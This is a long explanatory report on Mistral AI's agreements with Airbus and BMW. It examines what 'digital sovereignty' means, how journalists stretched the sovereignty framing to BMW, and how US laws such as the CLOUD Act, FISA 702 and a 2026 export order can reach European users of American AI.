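# Airbus, BMW and Mistral AI: the European digital sovereignty argument

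## What did Airbus and BMW agree with Mistral, and what does "sovereign AI" mean?

Mistral AI is a French company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) models and sells them to companies and governments, along with the software, computing capacity and engineering help needed to use them. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded it in Paris in 2023. On 28 May 2026 Mistral announced agreements with two of Europe's largest manufacturers, the aircraft maker Airbus and the carmaker BMW. Mistral and much of the press presented them as ways to reduce dependence on American technology, an aim usually called digital sovereignty. The agreements differ a good deal in scope and in stated purpose. Airbus named sovereignty as a requirement, but BMW's press release did not mention it.

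### Mistral and the AI Now Summit

Mistral had 15 people when it started work with its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, according to VentureBeat (2026). By May 2026 it employed 1,000, and its chief executive, Mensch, aimed for at least €1 billion in revenue that year. Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of revenue, and Mistral has contracts with the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces, AFP reported in *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). In September the company raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, in a round led by Samsung Electronics. It then had more than 125 large corporate customers, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

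Mistral presented the Airbus and BMW agreements at its first conference, the AI Now Summit, at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris. The main new product was Mistral for Industrial Engineering, which combines the company's language models with models that learn how physical objects behave. Mensch told the audience that AI already served office workers and programmers well but that other engineers were "underserved". Simulating a single variant of a wing can take hours or weeks, which limits how many ideas engineers can try. The French power company EDF had its own five-year agreement with Mistral, as ActuIA noted in *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026), and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines and Mistral's largest shareholder, described work already in use.

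### The Airbus agreement

Airbus will buy licences for everything Mistral sells. Airbus (2026) wrote in its press release that it may deploy the models "on-premises, in trusted clouds or wherever it makes sense". On-premises deployment means running a model on machines the customer owns or controls, instead of sending each request to the provider's servers. A trusted cloud is a rented service that meets a buyer's or a state's requirements on security and legal control. Airbus did not name one in May. In July it signed a multi-year agreement with Scaleway, a cloud company owned by the French group Iliad, for sensitive industrial and defence applications, as Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported in *Airbus picks Iliad's Scaleway for AI, defence work in sovereignty push* (2026). Scaleway's service is probably the kind of trusted cloud Airbus meant.

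The agreement also guarantees Airbus access to Mistral's leading researchers and "influence over the AI product roadmap". Airbus did not specify how much influence.

The release gives no duration, but AFP and other news outlets reported five years on the day it came out. Airbus's chief executive, Guillaume Faury, confirmed the figure on 22 June at the Paris Air Forum, in a discussion with Mensch transcribed as *Airbus and Mistral AI* (2026). He added that five years is a very long time in AI.

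Airbus listed four areas of work:

- **Industrial operations:** chiefly automating the technical documents that go with commercial aircraft and helicopters.
- **Engineering and design:** using AI-driven simulation to improve aircraft parts, and supporting engineers during development, testing and certification.
- **Next-generation products:** exploring models that run on board aircraft and spacecraft, for instance to recognise objects automatically.
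- **Sovereign defence applications:** cyber investigation and a coding assistant for military needs.

Airbus promised "highly secure on-premise deployments" for the defence work. Quartz (2026) described the settings as air-gapped, meaning cut off from the internet and all other outside networks, but Airbus did not use that word in its release.

Airbus called all four areas "potential" and said some had already begun, but didn't identify them. Judging by Faury's remarks in June, documentation is the most concrete case. To put an aircraft into service, Airbus has to turn design and production data into production documents, maintenance manuals and certification papers. The process is much the same for each aircraft, but the data differ, so people redo the work each time, with many errors and long cycles of correction. Faury wants AI to learn from the earlier documents and draft the new ones,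 with human experts validating the result. Mensch described teams of three Mistral experts, three Airbus experts and three people from the business concerned.

Faury also spoke of early progress on ideas for products, but he gave no details and expected some of the ideas to fail. The simulation and defence work that Airbus announced in May is still best described as "potential". When the moderator asked about productivity, Faury said, "today, we don't know, and right now, we're spending money". In November, Airbus extended the cooperation to cybersecurity, as La Lettre reported in *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

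### The BMW agreement

BMW's agreement covers one engineering problem, crash simulation. The company runs thousands of virtual crash tests every week and has kept the results, which now fill more than one petabyte (a million gigabytes). BMW contributes this archive and its engineers' knowledge, and Mistral contributes its ability to train models. They aim to build a model that learns from past simulations to help engineers analyse new ones faster and more accurately. In BMW's press release, *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*, Fischer calls this kind of system a Large Industry Model, an AI model that learns from a company's own engineering and simulation data, whereas a general-purpose model learns mostly from text that anyone could collect.

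BMW called the work "a first step" towards using such models elsewhere in vehicle development. Auffray's *Sur l'IA industrielle, BMW repense l'analyse des crash tests* lists aerodynamics, robotics and production processes as the next candidates. Mistral described its own role in larger terms than BMW did. Its summary of the day, *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), called the company "a central partner" for the whole Large Industry Model initiative.

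BMW's announcement omits several things that Airbus specified. BMW gave no duration for the agreement and didn't mention licences for Mistral's other products or any influence over Mistral's plans. It also didn't say whose machines would train and run the model. The release refers to "technical environments that allow AI systems to learn directly from BMW's development processes", which could belong to BMW, Mistral or a cloud company.

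Berthelot and Mackenzie (2026), in *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing*, noted that the parties did not disclose financial terms, and ActuIA found no contract volumes or deployment timetables. Nobody outside the companies can therefore tell whether these are large or modest commitments. The nearest public comparison in France is a framework agreement for Mistral licences at the state-owned financial group Caisse des Dépôts, worth up to €140 million over at most four years and starting with 40,000 licences. That figure is not a sound basis for estimating the value of the Airbus or BMW agreements, because office licences and custom engineering models are different products.

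### Weights, hyperscalers and the AI stack

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the company that trained it, as Airbus can when it runs a model on its own machines.

Many providers keep their models' weights (the numbers learned in training) private and let customers send requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that others can run it on their own machines under its licence. For example, Mistral AI's *Mistral Crash Dynamics (Crashtral)* describes the company's latest crash model, which predicts how a car deforms in a frontal impact and has up to 1.5 billion weights. Mistral previewed the model in December 2026 and promised to release the weights in January 2027.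 Mistral decides who may use it until then, after which any carmaker will be able to download it. A supplier can also give unpublished weights to a single customer under contract, so a model can run on-premises without being open to everyone.

The model is only one layer of the AI stack. The chips at the bottom do the arithmetic. Data centres house and power them, cloud software shares them out among users, the models run on top of that, and applications such as a document-drafting assistant let employees use the models. Hyperscalers are the very large cloud companies, chiefly the American firms Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google. They work at several layers, so a customer who rents computing power from one of them can easily end up using its cloud software and AI tools as well.

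Mistral also wants to cover most of the layers. Mensch told the summit that an AI provider has to "own the full stack", and the company is building data centres in France and Sweden. But it still relies on advanced chips from outside Europe. Fortune (2026) reported that Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, was asked about these chips at a conference and said "there is no equivalent in Europe" to the mostly American products, and that for now "it's really about getting control where we can". A company can therefore remove its dependence at one layer while still depending on suppliers at others. If Airbus runs a Mistral model on its own servers, it doesn't need a cloud company to answer requests, but it still needs another company's chips, and it needs Mistral for the next version of the model.

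### Two meanings of digital sovereignty

People use "digital sovereignty" to mean either making technology oneself or being free to choose and leave suppliers, wherever they are. Bernhard Rohleder, the head of Bitkom, an association of more than 2,200 companies in Germany's digital industry, combined the two meanings in a definition he gave to the German broadcaster DW. He said a country is digitally sovereign if it has "substantial capabilities in key technologies" and can "independently decide from which countries to source" the ones it does not develop (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). Rohleder thus assumes that even a sovereign country will import some of its technology.

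The two conditions can lead to opposite purchases. A manufacturer that uses one American and one Asian model, and could swap either within weeks, has plenty of choice but does not support European production. If it instead builds all its processes around one European supplier, it supports European production but may find it very hard to leave. Airbus falls somewhere in between. It has committed to a European company for five years, but Faury said it also works on AI with other partners, and the published terms do not make Mistral the only supplier.

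Rohleder was talking about countries. Few companies could make their own AI stack, so for a company "making it ourselves" tends to mean buying it from suppliers in its own part of the world. The narrower term, sovereign AI, broadly means AI whose models, data and computing stay under the control of either the user or the user's own jurisdiction. Sellers and buyers do not agree on which kind of control counts. Fortune described the promise in national terms, as a country keeping its models, data and computing power at home. Faury told the Paris Air Forum that Airbus had wanted partners who were "very European".

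Mistral AI, by contrast, defined its "sovereign AI layer" by what the customer controls: data that stay inside the organisation, models it can adapt, private and predictable computing, and working systems it can control and audit. This definition does not require a European supplier, and an American bank running Mistral's weights on its own servers would meet it. It is a sensible definition for a company that sells to Singapore and Morocco as well as to France, but most people understand something different when a European politician talks about sovereignty.

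### Secrecy, continuity and control

The argument is easier to judge if you ask what buyers fear. They have three main worries, and a product can settle one while doing little for the others.

Secrecy means that outsiders cannot read the buyer's data. Airbus has military programmes to protect, and a competitor could learn a lot about how BMW designs a car from a petabyte of crash results. Mensch made secrecy the core of his pitch at the Paris Air Forum, saying that customers can install Mistral's platform on their own infrastructure so that critical data and intellectual property never leave it. He called this a sovereignty issue for states and equally for any company with decades of accumulated knowledge.

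Continuity means that the service keeps working even if a supplier or a foreign government wants it to stop. People in this debate often call the power to cut off a service remotely a "kill switch". The worry became much more concrete about two weeks after the summit, when, as Kaufmann reported, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to shut foreigners out of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company said it would comply. Airbus and BMW cannot have had that episode in mind on 28 May. Continuity is also at risk when suppliers retire products for ordinary business reasons. Lample told the summit that Mistral had withdrawn its separate models for images, reasoning and coding and moved their functions into a newer one. A customer with its own copy of the old weights could keep using them if its licence allowed that, but one that only sent requests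 to Mistral's servers would have to switch to another model.

Control means that the buyer decides how the system is used and changed. This depends partly on what the supplier permits. Anthropic had tried to stop the US government from using its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, whereas Mensch told AFP that "choices about deployment and usage are not our business". His position is attractive to a defence ministry. Control also depends on whether the buyer has the technical ability to train the model on its own data, inspect what it does and replace it when it chooses. Mistral AI has written that sovereignty requires customers to control the models they run as well as where they run them.

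The Airbus terms address all three worries. On-premises deployment supports secrecy and can help with continuity, while access to researchers and a say in the roadmap give Airbus some control over how the technology develops. BMW's published terms mainly address control, because BMW gets a model shaped by its own data. Whether they also give BMW secrecy and continuity depends on where the model runs and who keeps the weights, which BMW has not published.

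## Who presented the deals as a matter of sovereignty?

Airbus and BMW published their press releases on the same day, and both quoted a Mistral executive. Only Airbus's discussed sovereignty, and neither mentioned the United States. The idea that both manufacturers were turning away from American suppliers came partly from Mistral, whose founders made the political case for European AI that month, and partly from journalists, who added it as background.

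### The two press releases

Airbus mentioned sovereignty twice. It wrote that the partnership would spread AI across its aircraft, helicopter, defence and space businesses "while adhering to strict security and sovereignty requirements", including for military and highly confidential work. It also titled the last of its four areas of work "Sovereign defence applications". Airbus didn't define either phrase or say who sets the requirements. They could be its own rules or conditions that defence ministries attach to their programmes. Airbus wrote that it would run the models wherever that makes sense "for Airbus and its customers", so some of the requirements probably come from customers.

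If Airbus applied these requirements when it chose a supplier, sovereignty was at least a condition of the purchase. That wouldn't explain why it picked Mistral over any other supplier that could meet them. Catherine Jestin, who runs Airbus's digital operations, credited Mistral with "high-performance models and made-to-measure support". Airbus also called Mistral "a European leader" in AI, but didn't mention American companies, American law or a wish to depend less on either.

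BMW gave only engineering reasons. In the English release, Fischer, a BMW spokesman, listed better quality, accuracy and speed in complex engineering tasks. Franz Decker, BMW's chief information officer, described Mistral's contribution as "model training capabilities", which BMW would combine with its own data. BMW did not describe Mistral as European or French, and the only hint of Mistral's origin is the dateline, "Munich / Paris".

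The German version of BMW Group (2026) also does not use the word *Souveränität* (sovereignty) or refer to American suppliers. It matches the English version almost sentence for sentence. The clearest difference is in the quotation from Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, who calls industrial AI "the new frontier" in English but in German says only that it is becoming more important to companies.

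On 7 July, BMW Group (2026) published a longer article about the project on its website, which also gave no reason for preferring a European supplier. The article explained how a specialised model could identify where a car's structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies engineers should examine.

### What Mistral told different audiences

On the day of the summit, Mistral described the two agreements in fairly restrained terms. It promised industrial customers "full control over proprietary data, IP, and production environments". It wrote of Airbus's "strict security requirements", omitting the half of Airbus's own phrase that mentioned sovereignty. Mistral (2026) used the full phrase on a customer page about Airbus, but wrote only about engineering on the matching page about BMW. Mistral did not attribute a sovereignty motive to BMW in any of these texts.

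Mensch had made a much more political argument on 12 May, when he testified under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry into the country's digital dependence. His testimony, in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), is mostly about electricity and trade. He argued that digital services are turning into AI, and that an AI company essentially turns electricity into tokens, the small pieces of text or images that models process and customers pay for. France has an average electricity surplus of almost 9 gigawatts. Mensch expected American companies, which can afford to build data centres before the demand arrives, to claim that surplus within two years. After that, anyone else would have to wait for new power stations. Europe therefore had to invest hundreds of billions of dollars straight away, he said, because "in two years, it will be too late".

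He added that electricity makes up only about 10 percent of the cost of a token. If Europe supplied the power and left the rest to foreign companies, 90 percent of the value would go abroad and pay for research there.

Mensch's estimate of the money at stake is less convincing. Mistral spends the equivalent of 10 percent of its wage bill on AI, and he assumed that all of Europe would do the same within three or four years. That would come to about €1 trillion, which would add to the trade deficit if Europe imported the technology. The official record gives the figure as a "trilliard", which Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine, translated as a sextillion. But Mistral is an AI company, so its own spending is a poor guide to what a hospital or a bakery will spend.

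Mensch told the inquiry to stop thinking of sovereignty as isolationism. He wanted Europe to have bargaining power, which he said it would gain by making some of its own digital services, and perhaps exporting them, rather than importing them all from the United States. He said Europe currently imports 80 percent of its digital services from hyperscalers. Paperjam reported that he ended by warning that "otherwise we will become a vassal state". French Tech Journal put the two-year deadline in the headline of *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers*, and the press was still repeating both the deadline and the vassal state warning at the time of the summit.

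Most of this argument concerns what governments should do, and it doesn't explain why a carmaker would choose Mistral. One part does apply to Airbus: Mensch said that anyone who uses AI in essential services, above all in defence, has to make sure nobody can cut off access. He also gave a commercial explanation that fits BMW rather well. He said that European companies are more open to partnerships and that Europe has many industrial champions. American competitors cannot easily copy this way of working, which makes the revenue easier to defend. BMW's agreement is such a partnership, in which the carmaker supplies the data and Mistral the training skills, and it makes commercial sense even for a company that doesn't fear Washington.

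Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, went further than Mensch in The Wall Street Journal that month, claiming that Europe needs its own superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. At the summit Mistral also announced that it was working towards artificial general intelligence, which would at least match people in every intellectual field. But when AFP asked Mensch about this, he gave the business reason that the most intelligent systems, suitably adapted, would do the most for companies. In the same interview he guaranteed "total sovereignty over weapons operation". He seems to have meant that the armed forces, rather than the supplier, decide how to use a weapon, which is something a buyer could want from a supplier in any country.

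Lacroix took a softer line again on 8 June, at a conference in Aspen, Colorado. "It's not really about not being American," he said, according to Gerut's *Getting control where we can* (2026). He wanted Mistral to be a global company and thought coming from Europe made it look "more neutral". Mistral could hardly have called for a break with American technology, since on the day it announced the Airbus and BMW agreements it also announced work for Amazon's Alexa+ assistant, as Berthelot and Mackenzie reported for Bloomberg.

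These positions are compatible, but Mistral adjusts its emphasis to the audience. It spoke to French legislators about vassalage, to manufacturers about control of their data, and to an American audience about neutrality. A journalist could find support for a strong sovereignty story in the remarks to legislators, but very little in what Mistral published about BMW.

### From Euronews to Quartz

The clearest case of journalists extending the sovereignty motive to BMW began at Euronews. Hajdari's *Airbus and BMW strike deals with France's Mistral* opened with "As European companies look for alternatives to US tech giants" and then said that Airbus and BMW had both partnered with Mistral. Hajdari did not attribute the opening claim to any source.

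Hajdari returned to the subject later, in the part about Airbus, writing that "the deal", in the singular, came as European companies and institutions were growing uneasy about their dependence on American AI providers. Hajdari listed data sovereignty, security and the reach of American law as the concerns, again without citing anyone. The part about BMW doesn't mention these concerns. Hajdari described that agreement as part of a "broader push by European manufacturers to use AI" in design, production and research. The article connects BMW with American suppliers only through its first sentence.

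Quartz then condensed the Euronews article, crediting Euronews as the source. It wrote that the deals came as European manufacturers sought to reduce their reliance on American AI providers, and that data sovereignty and security were "among their stated concerns".

Hajdari had written about companies and institutions in general, but Quartz wrote about manufacturers, just after describing two of them. Quartz also extended Hajdari's passage on unease from one deal to both, and changed growing "uneasy" to an effort to reduce reliance. Most importantly, it added the word "stated". With these changes, a reader would reasonably conclude that BMW has publicly said it worries about data sovereignty. Hajdari reported no such statement by BMW or Airbus, although Airbus's own release contained sovereignty requirements that could have been cited.

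Quartz also published the claim on its German site, where it translated "stated concerns" as "erklärten Anliegen". The German phrase is closer to "declared aims" and sounds, if anything, firmer. German readers could learn from Quartz of a motive that BMW had left out of its own German press release.

The writer was probably just summarizing another outlet's article quickly. Quartz had added the term "air-gapped" to its account of the Airbus agreement in much the same way. But the phrase "according to Euronews" makes the claim look better supported than it is.

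### How other journalists told the story

Few other journalists went as far as Quartz, which drew on another outlet and presented Mistral's sales pitch as the buyers' motive. Several attributed the sovereignty argument only to Mistral. VentureBeat wrote that Mistral wanted to be the supplier for companies that "refuse to hand their most sensitive data to American hyperscalers". That describes the customers Mistral hopes to attract, though readers could easily apply it to Airbus and BMW, the main customers in the article. Techzine, a European trade publication, used VentureBeat as a source and reported only that Mistral was trying to set itself apart from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

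American Machinist's *Airbus, BMW Select AI Partner* also listed "European digital sovereignty" among the things Mistral emphasises. The Next Web's *Mistral launches Industrial Engineering AI with Airbus, BMW and EDF* treated the news mainly as a product launch, and argued that European industrial customers who care about sovereignty would look favourably on a French supplier. It raised the question of whether Mistral's products would replace the customers' own AI programmes or only run beside them as pilots.

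ActuIA was more sceptical than most. It followed the two releases closely, describing the Airbus applications as sovereign and BMW's stated goal as faster engineering and more accurate safety tests. It judged Mistral's sovereignty positioning "not merely rhetorical", because large European customers in sensitive sectors do ask for it, but doubted that this was enough to set the company apart. It compared Mistral with Anthropic, which had announced a partnership the same month with the Japanese group Hitachi, covering about 290,000 employees. Both AI companies want to build their models into the operations of large industrial groups, but Anthropic emphasises productivity. The comparison suggests that a manufacturer can have good reasons to sign an agreement like BMW's wherever its supplier comes from.

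AFP has a commercial relationship with Mistral, whose chatbot may draw on the agency's articles to answer questions. AFP disclosed this in its interview with Mensch and in *French AI firm Mistral announces deals with BMW, Airbus*, and it is a fair reason to read both with some care. But the latter, shorter report is about Mistral's growth in a sector that American and Chinese companies dominate, and it attributes no sovereignty motive to BMW or Airbus. AFP's account of why the two companies bought from Mistral shows no obvious sign of the relationship. Berthelot and Mackenzie didn't present the deals as a matter of sovereignty either. They compared Mistral with other companies that apply AI to the physical world, such as the British simulation start-up PhysicsX.

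The car industry press treated the BMW agreement as engineering news. Just Auto, Automotive Testing Technology International and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *BMW partners with Mistral AI to boost AI application use* all covered crash simulation and specialised models. So did Le Monde Informatique's *BMW s'appuie sur Mistral pour simuler ses crash tests*, which a French journalist adapted in June from an article by Bernd Reder of the German edition of the magazine CIO. All four rely heavily on BMW's press release, so they are weak evidence of what BMW privately thought, but they show that journalists in both countries could explain the agreement without mentioning American suppliers.

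The strongest claims about sovereignty were about Airbus alone. Travolution's *Airbus partners with Mistral AI to deploy sovereign AI* called the agreement a clear signal at a time when Europe was pursuing digital sovereignty. Großwald's *Airbus Partners With Mistral AI for Sovereign Models* (2026), from a defence newsletter, called it "insurance against dependence on American model providers" whose terms Washington can change. It compared the choice to European governments' decisions about American rocket launchers and air defence systems, in which a country may give up some capability to keep control.

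This is a plausible interpretation of a purchase by a defence company, and Großwald labelled part of it as its own reading. But the newsletter also referred to a "trusted European cloud", where Airbus had written only "trusted clouds", and it claimed that Airbus's military work rules out American clouds altogether, which Airbus hadn't said.

The table sets the wording of the main texts side by side.

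| Source | On Airbus | On BMW |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus, press release | "strict security and sovereignty requirements" | Not covered |
| Fischer and BMW Group, English and German releases | Not covered | Quality, accuracy and speed in engineering |
| Mistral AI, summit summary | "full control of critical data" | AI models for crash simulation and similar work |
| Hajdari, Euronews | Part of a search for alternatives to "US tech giants" | The same in the first sentence, then engineering only |
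| Quartz | Manufacturers' "stated concerns" include data sovereignty | The same |
| Berthelot and Mackenzie, Bloomberg | AI for aircraft, helicopters and space | Solving problems in manufacturing and research |
| ActuIA | "ethical, reliable, and sovereign" applications | Faster engineering and more accurate safety tests |
| Großwald | Insurance against American suppliers | Not covered |

### Was it fair to include BMW?

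Reporters are supposed to supply context, and the unease Hajdari described is real and prompted the French parliamentary inquiry. According to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*, a summary of the inquiry's final report, the deputies described France as "vassalised", and the rapporteur wanted economists to assess what would happen if the United States used a general kill switch.

Much of the talk at Mistral's summit was also about sovereignty. Business Insider's *I Went to Mistral’s Summit and Heard a Clear Message About AI* (2026) compared the event to a "campaign rally for Europe's AI ambitions" and quoted people who raised the subject themselves. Rodolphe Saadé, head of the shipping company CMA CGM, which had worked with Mistral for two years, mentioned geopolitical uncertainty and the need to protect data, and said that "having a French solution is definitely helpful". Jan van den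 Bremen of the consultancy Accenture said that companies and governments had become more conscious of data sovereignty.

Press releases are also poor evidence of motive. A company has little to gain from announcing that it distrusts its American suppliers, particularly if it plans to keep buying from them. Sovereignty may therefore have played some part in BMW's decision even though BMW did not mention it.

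Sovereignty may equally have played no part. Saadé and van den Bremen spoke for their own companies, and evidence that many European companies are worried can't show what BMW wanted from this agreement. BMW gave a sufficient reason: it has an enormous archive of crash simulations and wants a specialist to help it train a model on them. Hajdari's opening sentence encourages readers to infer a different reason, because "as" suggests a cause without quite asserting one. Adding that BMW had not mentioned sovereignty would have kept the context and avoided the false impression.

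The sovereignty framing is fair for Airbus, which named sovereignty as a requirement, as long as it doesn't attribute to Airbus a complaint about American suppliers, which the company's release didn't make. Hajdari's version is defensible as background to the summit but stretches the evidence by including BMW. Quartz did worse than stretch the evidence, because it said BMW had stated a concern, and whether BMW did so is a matter of fact. Its account of BMW's motives paraphrases sentences for which Euronews gave no source.

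## What can US law do to a European company that uses American AI?

Under US law, the government can force an American AI provider to hand over a European company's data, which threatens secrecy, or to stop serving the company, which threatens continuity. Both powers depend on extraterritorial laws, meaning laws that a state applies to conduct or data outside its own territory, but they rest on different statutes and call for different defences. For example, an encryption key held in Europe can keep the company's files private, but it can't stop the provider from cutting off access to a model hosted in the US.

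### How a US warrant reaches data in Europe

The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act of 2018, usually called the CLOUD Act, concerns evidence of crime. Richard (2025) explained in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, written for the French Senate, that the act lets the US government compel a provider of communications or remote computing services to preserve or disclose a customer's messages and records. The duty covers everything in the provider's possession, custody or control, inside or outside the United States.

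Suppose American prosecutors suspect a European manufacturer of paying a bribe, and an American cloud company holds the manufacturer's email. If the suspected crime falls under US jurisdiction, the prosecutors can ask an American judge for a warrant. They must show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to think that the email contains evidence of that crime. If the judge agrees, they serve the warrant on the cloud company. They don't have to ask a French or German court, or go through the manufacturer. The cloud company can challenge the warrant, but if it loses, it must hand over the data.

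A data centre in Europe does not remove the exposure, because the law's reach depends on who controls the data, not on where they are stored. An American parent company can normally instruct the subsidiary that runs its servers in Paris or Frankfurt. In 2025, Microsoft finished its "EU Data Boundary", a programme to store and process European customers' data in Europe. That may help with European data protection rules, but Microsoft still controls the data.

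The law can also reach some companies that aren't American. A report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, notes that it covers the US subsidiaries of foreign groups, and Richard says it also covers non-American companies with American customers. Mistral does work for Amazon, so having its head office in France may not protect it entirely. But an American court would first have to find that it had jurisdiction over Mistral, which would be much harder to establish than jurisdiction over Microsoft.

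European law can forbid a disclosure that an American judge orders. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. Crash simulations contain hardly any personal data, but the EU's Data Act of 2023 requires cloud providers to take technical, organisational and legal steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU. A provider facing conflicting obligations can ask the American judge to weigh the European law, but the judge may still order disclosure, and the provider would then have to violate either the order or European law.

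### Intelligence collection without a warrant

Intelligence agencies can use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) without suspecting the target of a crime. According to Richard, it lets American authorities collect, without a warrant, foreigners' personal data from servers that US-based cloud providers manage, including servers outside the United States.

In 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the arrangement that then allowed companies to send personal data to the United States. It found that American intelligence collection was disproportionate and that Europeans had too few ways to challenge it. A newer arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, permits transfers to American companies that certify their compliance, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon. It survived a legal challenge in September 2025 from Philippe Latombe, the French deputy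 who later chaired the parliamentary inquiry at which Mensch testified. A European company can therefore use these providers lawfully, but that does not guarantee that its data stay secret.

Outsiders know little about how often the agencies use section 702 against any one provider's customers. A Google representative told Latombe's inquiry that US rules allow the company to publish only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Congress was debating section 702 again at the time.

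Choosing a European supplier helps only against US powers that work through American companies. Executive Order 12333 also authorises American intelligence agencies to gather information abroad by their own technical means, including in bulk. Using a French supplier does not prevent an agency from tapping a cable or breaking into a server.

### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned two executives of Microsoft France. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists them as Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, technical director for the public sector. Senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US authorities without France's explicit agreement, and he said he could not, according to PPC Land, a trade publication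 on digital marketing. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, a central purchasing body for schools, town halls and local administrations, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*.

ActuIA quoted the Microsoft side as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data". It also reported Microsoft's assurance that no European company or public body had been affected so far.

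Carniaux's answer confirmed a legal duty that any reader of the CLOUD Act could have worked out. The senators had asked him to promise "never", which no representative of a company under American jurisdiction could honestly have done. His answer mattered because European sales material tends to emphasize where data are stored, and a Microsoft lawyer was conceding under oath that location alone doesn't determine whether US authorities can demand them.

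In its final report, summarised in the Sénat's *L’urgence d’agir pour éviter la sortie de route*, the senators' inquiry called the decision to host France's national health data platform with Microsoft a clear error, if not a political failing, because the company is exposed to American law.

### How the cloud companies replied

Microsoft, Google and AWS gave their fullest public reply on 13 May 2026, when they testified under oath to the inquiry, one day after Mensch. Latombe said the three companies hold 70 percent of the European cloud market. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records the exchange.

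Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, said the CLOUD Act doesn't allow automatic or mass access, since access to content requires a judge's approval and evidence of a serious, specific crime. Microsoft promises in its contracts to challenge every request in court, and she said it had won a case in the American federal courts over a FISA order. She also compared the CLOUD Act to the EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation, which lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. The comparison shows that the US isn't alone in claiming such powers, but it does little to reassure a company worried specifically about the US government.

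The companies also said they had disclosed very little. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft had never handed over a European public administration's data and had had one case involving a private company in the past three years. This seems to conflict with the assurance ActuIA reported in 2025, unless the case came later or the two statements counted different things. Arnaud David of AWS said the company had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to any request, including secret ones. Latombe found such precise counts surprising for a secret procedure and asked why Congress kept debating the laws if they led to so few disclosures.

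Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked what happens when a provider has exhausted its appeals. De Bilbao said she was not a specialist and offered to reply in writing. David called the situation hypothetical. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google said his company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates. Because the other two companies did not say no, Chatelain concluded that they would hand over the data. She was probably right, because a company that has lost its last appeal can lawfully refuse only if it cannot access the data.

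The sworn figures suggest that disclosure is unlikely for an ordinary manufacturer. They are less reassuring for a company with military programmes, which has to plan for rare events and for governments that behave differently from past ones.

### Encryption and data that a model has to process

The best defence for all three companies is technical, because a provider can hand over only what it can obtain. De Bilbao said Microsoft cannot supply readable data if customers have encrypted it and keep the keys in their own vault. AWS said its Nitro hardware prevents its operators from seeing customers' data. But according to Richard, the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI considers encryption insufficient as a general answer, notably because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too.

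A customer that holds its own encryption keys can protect stored data, but an AI model normally needs data it can read. If BMW encrypted its crash archive and held the only key, a cloud company served with a warrant could hand over only scrambled files. When an engineer sends a question to a hosted language model, however, the question is encrypted only in transit. The provider's server decrypts it so the model can process it, and the answer is also readable there until the server encrypts it to send back. Training requires readable data on a larger scale, since a model can't learn how a door pillar buckles from encrypted crash files.

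Confidential computing, which de Bilbao also mentioned, narrows this gap. The processor decrypts the data only inside a sealed area that the cloud company's staff cannot inspect, and the customer can arrange to release its key only to that area. This is a serious protection if the customer runs its own model there, but the customer still has to trust the design of the chip and the software around it, which often come from American companies. Customers also usually buy AI in a different way, by sending requests to the developer's service.

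When a European company uses a model hosted by an American provider, it matters a great deal how long the provider keeps the company's requests, because a warrant can't produce records that have already been deleted. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it required customers of the model to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It acknowledged that it had lost some goodwill with customers as a result. The purpose is reasonable, but the policy also leaves a month of usable records that a court could order Anthropic to hand over. A customer that runs a model on its own machines leaves no such records with the provider.

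### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was offered only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday.

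The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Under American export law, "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore applied to a company in Toulouse, a Canadian engineer visiting Seattle and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

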